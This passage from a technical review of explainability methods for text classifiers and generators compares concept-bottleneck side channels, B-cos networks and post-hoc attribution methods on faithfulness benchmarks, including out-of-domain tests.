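A side channel carries the extra information separately, so the concept scores are less likely to encode it. But the network may then ignore the concepts. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, describe the extreme case, in which a single unnamed number encodes the class and a linear layer copies it to the output. Every step after the concept layer is easy to follow, but none of them explains the prediction in terms of the concepts.

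Their Sidechannel Independence Score measures how often a model makes the same prediction with its side channel disabled:

$$\mathrm{SIS}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\mathbb{1}\,[\,y_x=\bar y_x\,]$$

Here *D* is a set of test inputs, *y* is the normal prediction and *ȳ* is the prediction when the side channel has a value that doesn't depend on the input. The bracket is 1 if the two predictions match and 0 if they don't.

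In the restaurant review, the named concepts contributed −0.6 and the remainder +0.2. Setting the remainder to zero leaves the verdict negative, which counts as a match. If the remainder had been +0.8, the verdict would have been positive, and disabling the remainder would have changed it. But a remainder of −5 would also count as a match, even though it supplied most of the logit. A high score therefore shows that the concepts would have been enough for the same verdict, not that they produced it. Guide Labs' coverage measure, which compares the sizes of the contributions, would detect the −5 case.

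Debot and Marra found that leading models depend heavily on their side channels when trained only for accuracy. Adding a penalty for predictions that change when the side channel is turned off substantially reduced this dependence. They also showed that a simple final layer can make the problem worse. If a verdict is negative when exactly one of two concepts is present and positive otherwise, no linear layer can compute it from those concepts. The model then has to use the side channel, even though the concepts fully determine the answer.

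CB-LLM's training against leakage into the side channel greatly improved control over the generated text, which is good evidence that the concepts affect the output. It doesn't prove that the side channel is free of concept information, because the training only has to stop a small linear classifier from detecting the concepts, and information can remain in a form that such a classifier would miss. Similarly, Mahinpei and colleagues found that when a model was trained to make its concept representations uncorrelated, each still contained enough information to predict the other concepts. The control test also set one activation to 100, probably far above its normal range. By Guide Labs' validity condition, such a test provides little evidence about the concept's role in ordinary text.

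Steerling-8B reports its remainder instead of trying to eliminate it. Users can see that about an eighth of the total contribution is unexplained, but not what that part contains. Havasi and colleagues tested a side channel of yes-or-no values and found that correcting the named concepts still improved predictions. In the bird task, corrections helped less at first than in a model trained on every concept, but the difference soon disappeared.

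### How these failures compare with those of post-hoc methods

Guide Labs argues that post-hoc methods usually fail on agreement (as gradients can) or validity (as deleting words can). Word scores are easier to interpret, however, because a score for "dull" refers to a word the user can see in the review, while a score for "overpriced" refers to whatever the concept network has learned to detect. A concept bottleneck makes the arithmetic exact, but it is less clear what its quantities mean.

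Guide Labs also argues that a fixed list of concepts makes explanations more consistent, since models that perform equally well can otherwise get contradictory explanations. The list keeps the concepts' names the same across models, but not necessarily their meanings. In an artificial task, Mahinpei and colleagues found that the correct concept labels allowed 74.5% accuracy, while the concept network's scores allowed 95.9%. Changing only the function that produced the scores lowered accuracy to 89.5%. The two networks had the same concepts, but their scores carried different amounts of extra information.

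Leakage is easy to miss because it doesn't directly reduce a model's performance, as *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out. Some checks also require more access than a user is likely to have. The shuffled-label test, for example, requires the training data and a second round of training, so in practice the developer usually has to run it.

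## What happens when both kinds of explanation are tested side by side?

When Wang and colleagues compared built-in and post-hoc explanations on DistilBERT, the built-in ones did better on every measure. But the main comparison used two different networks, an ordinary DistilBERT and one converted to the B-cos architecture. When both kinds of explanation were tested on the same converted network, the built-in one still did better, but its lead was less than half as large on two of the three datasets.

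### The DistilBERT experiment

Wang and colleagues tested the models on sorting news articles by topic (AG News), classifying film reviews (IMDb) and detecting hate speech (HateXplain). For each task they fine-tuned an ordinary DistilBERT and a B-cos version, whose word scores add up exactly to the logit. The exponent *B* was 1.25 for IMDb and 1.5 for the other two tasks.

The post-hoc explanations of the ordinary models came from five methods: attention weights, gradient times input, LIME, Shapley values and sequential integrated gradients. Sequential integrated gradients move one word at a time from a baseline to its actual embedding while the other words stay fixed. With enough steps, a word's score equals its occlusion score, so the method, like occlusion, misses duplicated evidence.

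Two of the three measures were comprehensiveness and sufficiency, averaged over the top 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of tokens. The third was the Sequence Pointing Game, a new version of the pointing game. It joins passages from different classes into one text and measures how much of the explanation for each class falls on the matching passage. For example, if a text combines a sports story and a science story, and the explanation for "sport" puts 80% of its positive score on the sports story while the explanation for "science" puts 70% on the science story, the result is the average, 75. Attention weights always get 50 on such a text because they are the same for both classes. If 80% of the attention falls on the sports story, only 20% is left for the science story.

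The table shows comprehensiveness (multiplied by 100) and the pointing score. Higher is better for both.

| Explanation | AG News, compr. | IMDb, compr. | HateXplain, compr. | AG News, pointing | IMDb, pointing | HateXplain, pointing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 26.4 | 31.6 | 30.6 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Gradient times input | 19.3 | 23.8 | 25.1 | 53.7 | 49.2 | 46.6 |
| Sequential integrated gradients | 30.8 | 47.2 | 41.1 | 67.9 | 60.7 | 58.6 |
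| LIME | 52.6 | 58.6 | 31.6 | 77.6 | 61.1 | 56.5 |
| Shapley values | 52.6 | 63.3 | 48.7 | 82.6 | 70.3 | 64.4 |
| B-cos, on the converted model | 61.9 | 76.3 | 57.2 | 86.8 | 72.7 | 74.9 |

B-cos also had the best sufficiency on all three datasets. Its scores were −1.0, −1.3 and −4.5, compared with −0.6, 2.9 and 0.9 for the best post-hoc method. A negative score means the model was more confident when it saw only the top-ranked words than when it saw the whole text.

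The pointing game doesn't use masks, but its spliced texts are also unlike the training data. Wang and colleagues built them from passages that the ordinary model classified correctly with at least 75% confidence, and used the same texts for the B-cos model. This choice probably favoured the ordinary model, if it favoured either.

### The same test on one model

Raw deletion scores aren't comparable between models, but the first preprint of the study has a fairer comparison, in which Wang and colleagues also applied the five post-hoc methods to the converted DistilBERT. The table shows how far B-cos led the best of them in comprehensiveness. (The preprint's IMDb scores differ slightly from the later ones above, which give a lead of 13.0 points instead of 12.4.)

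| Best post-hoc method applied to | AG News | IMDb | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DistilBERT | 9.3 | 12.4 | 8.5 |
| Converted DistilBERT | 3.7 | 5.8 | 12.5 |

After conversion, the best post-hoc score rose by 5.6 points on AG News and 6.6 on IMDb. More than half of the original lead on these datasets therefore came from the change of model. On HateXplain, the best post-hoc score fell by 4.0 points, so the lead grew.

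B-cos's leads on the converted model are better evidence, because both kinds of explanation rank the words for the same network. LIME and Shapley values also work by removing words, which should help them in a deletion test, yet B-cos still beat them. But these leads apply only to the converted model, not to an ordinary DistilBERT.

The competing methods were also weaker than they could have been. The Shapley values came from only 25 samples per text, and more samples would reduce their random error, which might narrow the 3.7-point lead on AG News. The DistilBERT comparison leaves out DecompX, which had the best comprehensiveness on AG News with an ordinary BERT, 7.2 points ahead of the next post-hoc method. It also includes no built-in design other than B-cos.

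### Results on BERT and RoBERTa

The tests on BERT and RoBERTa include DecompX and ordinary models trained with Saloss, which adds a term to the training loss to make post-hoc explanations more faithful. The Saloss software doesn't support DistilBERT. Each post-hoc figure in this table is the best score among six methods.

| Model and dataset | Post-hoc on ordinary model, compr. | Post-hoc on Saloss model, compr. | B-cos, compr. | Post-hoc on ordinary model, pointing | Post-hoc on Saloss model, pointing | B-cos, pointing |
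|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, AG News | 52.2 | 59.4 | 64.2 | 84.5 | 76.2 | 87.9 |
| BERT, IMDb | 58.3 | 65.4 | 74.2 | 71.3 | 70.2 | 70.4 |
| BERT, HateXplain | 44.9 | 58.7 | 59.7 | 67.2 | 72.4 | 77.6 |
| RoBERTa, AG News | 50.0 | 61.5 | 62.5 | 90.4 | 74.2 | 86.6 |
| RoBERTa, IMDb | 49.2 | 65.5 | 73.9 | 72.8 | 74.4 | 74.1 |
| RoBERTa, HateXplain | 46.9 | 55.8 | 51.3 | 70.2 | 65.6 | 74.0 |

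Wang and colleagues describe B-cos explanations as consistently more faithful than post-hoc ones. This claim is slightly too strong, because B-cos had the best score in 14 of the 18 comparisons on these two models when sufficiency is included. Saloss removed much of B-cos's lead in comprehensiveness, and the Saloss model scored higher on HateXplain with RoBERTa. A developer could therefore get higher scores by training an ordinary model differently, without changing its architecture. However, these comparisons are again between different models, and the B-cos models were more accurate than the Saloss ones on AG News and HateXplain.

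Wang and colleagues compared B-cos with one other built-in design, a BERT model that selects a rationale before it predicts and was trained on rationales marked by people. On HateXplain, this model scored 36.1 for comprehensiveness, compared with 59.7 for B-cos BERT, but it was more accurate, at 80.1% against 78.6%.

### Which parts of the design matter

To find out what the scores depend on, Wang and colleagues changed one feature at a time, but only with BERT on HateXplain.

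| Version | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Pointing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full B-cos BERT | 78.6% | 59.7 | −4.9 | 77.6 |
| Exponent *B* = 1 | 78.1% | 57.2 | −2.6 | 70.2 |
| Usual loss instead of binary cross-entropy | 79.0% | 49.2 | −7.9 | 79.2 |
| Biases and final activation function kept | 77.7% | 52.2 | −3.8 | 74.3 |
| Full B-cos BERT, explained by gradient times input | 78.6% | 44.9 | −0.6 | 53.6 |
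| Ordinary BERT, explained by its matrix product | 80.8% | 44.9 | 2.8 | 70.2 |

For the last row, the team multiplied together the matrices of an ordinary BERT and ignored its biases. The resulting explanations matched DecompX and Shapley values on comprehensiveness for that model (both 44.9) and beat them on pointing scores. The calculation behind B-cos explanations is therefore a competitive post-hoc method even when the model has not been converted to B-cos.

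Replacing binary cross-entropy with the usual loss lowered comprehensiveness by 10.4 points but slightly improved sufficiency and the pointing score. Binary cross-entropy may make the predicted probability fall more easily when words are removed, which would raise comprehensiveness without improving the explanation.

The exponent *B* improved the explanations, but its apparent gain in accuracy disappeared when results were averaged over three training runs. At *B* = 2.5, comprehensiveness dropped to 27.1, but the pointing score was still 77.3. Many scores are near zero at that exponent, which makes the order of deletion nearly arbitrary but hardly affects the pointing game.

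Pretraining also matters. On IMDb, a B-cos network that started from random weights had a pointing score of 60.9, compared with 70.7 for B-cos BERT. The 20 extra epochs on Wikipedia raised B-cos BERT's score to 75.0. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether the same extra training helps DistilBERT.

### Accuracy and running time

The conversion makes the classifier somewhat less accurate. For BERT on IMDb, accuracy fell from 94.1% to 91.0%, so the model made about 50% more errors. Wang and colleagues put the loss on AG News and HateXplain at about 1%, but their own figures for HateXplain show a drop of about 2 points, from 80.8% to 78.6%. They show DistilBERT's accuracy only in a chart.

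Once a B-cos model has been built, explaining its outputs takes little compute. In a comparison using BERT on IMDb reviews, B-cos explanations took less time and memory than the strong post-hoc methods. Estimating Shapley values for a 500-token review with 25 random token orders takes roughly 12,500 runs of the model, whereas the B-cos scores come from the matrices of a single run.

This requires the developer to do a round of training. On a powerful graphics processor, five epochs of B-cos BERT took about 50 minutes on IMDb (about 10 minutes each) and over three hours on AG News (about 40 minutes each). That adds little work for a company that would fine-tune a model anyway, but one that already has a fine-tuned DistilBERT has to train and check a replacement.

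### Ratings by people

Wang and colleagues also asked five people to rate explanations from 1 to 5 on how easy they were to understand and how well they matched human reasoning. The raters saw 50 news articles and 50 posts from HateXplain. Each came with a B-cos explanation of the converted BERT and three post-hoc explanations of the ordinary one, in random order. The raters scored the B-cos explanations significantly higher on both questions.

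These ratings measure plausibility, not faithfulness. The instructions may also have favoured B-cos, because they defined a good explanation as one that highlights only the most relevant words and avoids distracting details, and a B-cos exponent above 1 concentrates the scores on fewer words. The study used only short texts, under 40 tokens for news and under 25 for posts. Ratings might have been different for long reviews, where readers need more help.

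### Negation and spurious words

B-cos explanations handle negation unreliably. Wang and colleagues found that a phrase such as "not good" usually gets a total score that fits its meaning, but the score for "good" alone may be positive in one review and negative in another. The "not bad" example showed the same limitation of word scores, which remains even when the scores add up exactly.

The conversion can also make a model rely more on misleading words. About 60% of the texts in HateXplain count as toxic, and some words for social groups occur often in them. Wang and colleagues looked at test posts containing the word "black", of which 49.0% were toxic. An ordinary BERT classified 52.9% of these posts as toxic. The B-cos models classified 59.8% as toxic at *B* = 1, 56.9% at *B* = 1.5 and 73.5% at *B* = 2.5.

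These percentages all fit a sample of 102 posts. If that was the sample size, the B-cos model with the recommended exponent of 1.5 labelled only four more posts toxic than the ordinary model, which could be chance. With an exponent of 2.5, the increase was 21 posts, which is much harder to attribute to chance. That model also gave more weight to the special tokens at the start and end of the text, which carry no meaning. Wang and colleagues saw no bias towards one label on AG News or IMDb, where the classes are balanced. They examined bias only in BERT, so it isn't clear whether DistilBERT, which has fewer layers, would show more bias or less.

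In one case, the B-cos models wrongly classified a post about racism in America as toxic, and their explanations attributed the verdict mainly to the word "blacks". When the team replaced that word with "whites", the probability of "toxic" fell from 93% to 9% in the model with *B* = 1.5, which confirmed the explanation. An ordinary model might have made the error less often, but an analyst would have had to find its cause with a less reliable method.

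### Text generators

Wang and colleagues also converted two text generators, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, with a small exponent of 1.1. They tested whether explanations picked out the word that should determine the next one, such as "Katherine" for "herself" in "Katherine can't help herself". Each explanation's score is 1 divided by the rank of the correct word, so first place gives 1 and second place 0.5.

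On nine kinds of grammatical sentence, B-cos GPT-2 averaged 0.756, and the best post-hoc method, ALTI-Logit, averaged 0.739 on the ordinary GPT-2. But B-cos scored highest on only two of the nine kinds, and on one it did worse than random scores. Its lead was larger on Llama, at 0.697 against 0.620 for occlusion. B-cos and two post-hoc methods all scored a perfect 1 on GPT-2 in the task of choosing the right name, which GPT-2 performs with a known circuit. On Llama, B-cos scored 0.991 and occlusion 0.477, but the study didn't run ALTI-Logit on that model.

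The test assumes that the models use the word that grammar requires. This is reasonable when a model gets the answer right, but the test doesn't measure what the model actually used.

The converted generators predicted text about as well as the originals. The average loss on new web text went from 3.10 to 3.04 for GPT-2 and from 2.51 to 2.64 for Llama. (The paper calls these numbers perplexities, but they are far too low and are probably the logarithms of perplexities.) Only the converted models were trained further on text from the same source, so conversion may have worsened prediction more than these numbers show.

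### Unfamiliar kinds of text

The classifiers above were all tested on the kind of text they had trained on. In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), who had earlier developed Saloss, tested classifiers on a different kind. They used two groups of three review datasets. The first group consisted of single-sentence film reviews (SST), IMDb and Yelp, and the second consisted of Amazon reviews of digital music, groceries and musical instruments. They trained models on one dataset and tested them on the other two in its group, which gave 12 pairs of training and test datasets. None of the models was distilled.

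For post-hoc explanations, they applied five methods to BERT and measured sufficiency and comprehensiveness. To allow for differences in how models respond to missing text, they divided comprehensiveness by the drop in probability when zeros replace the entire input:

$$\text{normalised comprehensiveness}=\frac{\max\bigl(0,\;p(x)-p(x\setminus r)\bigr)}{\max\bigl(0,\;p(x)-p(\mathbf{0})\bigr)}$$

If deleting the top words lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.65, a drop of 0.30, and an input of zeros lowers it to 0.35, a drop of 0.60, the result is 0.30/0.60, or 0.5.

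Explanation scores often rose on unfamiliar text, although they were expected to fall. With a model trained on Yelp, DeepLIFT's comprehensiveness was 0.16 on Yelp, 0.21 on SST and 0.23 on IMDb. Random scores also rose, from 0.12 to 0.17 and 0.19. DeepLIFT's lead over random scores was 0.04 on all three datasets, so the apparent improvement came entirely from the model's response to deletion.

In some cases, post-hoc methods were no better than chance. When a model trained on reviews of instruments classified reviews of groceries, random scores had a comprehensiveness of 0.27, compared with 0.22 for attention, 0.25 for DeepLIFT, 0.27 for gradient times input and 0.29 for integrated gradients. Only attention weights multiplied by their gradients did clearly better, at 0.51, and this method had the best scores on every dataset. Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend trusting a method on unfamiliar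 text only if it beats random scores.

They judged select-then-predict models by a different standard, which was whether the models still classified correctly. The two models were FRESH, which is built on BERT, and HardKuma, which uses an LSTM and trains its selector and predictor together. The table shows macro F1 for seven of the 12 combinations. The FRESH scores are for the version that selects words by attention multiplied by its gradient.

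| Trained on, tested on | BERT, full text | FRESH | LSTM, full text | HardKuma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, IMDb | 84.3 | 81.8 | 71.9 | 65.7 |
| SST, Yelp | 87.9 | 88.1 | 68.7 | 67.7 |
| IMDb, SST | 85.8 | 80.9 | 77.5 | 73.6 |
| IMDb, Yelp | 91.0 | 87.8 | 41.0 | 47.2 |
| Yelp, SST | 86.8 | 59.3 | 80.4 | 72.4 |
| Yelp, IMDb | 88.6 | 78.0 | 84.5 | 73.3 |
| Groceries, instruments | 64.5 | 63.8 | 55.9 | 57.4 |

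HardKuma's performance did not differ significantly from the full-text LSTM's in 9 of the 12 combinations. With the better selection methods, FRESH's performance did not differ significantly from the full-text BERT's in 5 of the 12. Chrysostomou and Aletras conclude that select-then-predict models can work on unfamiliar text without a large loss of accuracy.

The count of nine makes HardKuma look better than it is. A lack of significance over five training runs doesn't mean that two models perform equally. HardKuma and the LSTM differ by almost four points or more in five of the table's combinations, but at most three differences were significant, so at least two sizeable gaps were counted as "not different". One of them was from IMDb to Yelp, where both models did so badly that matching the LSTM means little. FRESH usually scored higher than HardKuma despite its lower count, because it uses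 BERT, a stronger network.

Both designs did poorly when they moved from Yelp reviews to the film reviews in SST. FRESH scored 27.5 points lower on SST than the full-text BERT. HardKuma tends to keep the rationale length it learned in training. It kept 57% of the words on SST when it had trained on SST, but only 14% when it had trained on Yelp. A selector that has learned to pick a few words from a long restaurant review may leave out words that matter in a single sentence about a film.

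The study doesn't show which kind of explanation is more faithful on unfamiliar text, because it tests the faithfulness of only the post-hoc explanations. It assumes that the select-then-predict models are faithful and measures only their accuracy. A selector that signals its answer through which words it selects could still score well on accuracy.

Chrysostomou and Aletras also checked whether the post-hoc methods with the best deletion scores supplied the best words for FRESH. The rank correlation between sufficiency and FRESH's performance was 0.97 on SST, but −0.67 when a model trained on Yelp classified SST. Only 4 of the correlations were significant, but each compares a handful of methods, so only a nearly perfect correlation could reach significance. Still, a developer who wants to build FRESH from post-hoc scores can't rely on deletion tests to choose the method, and has to train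 and test the resulting classifiers.
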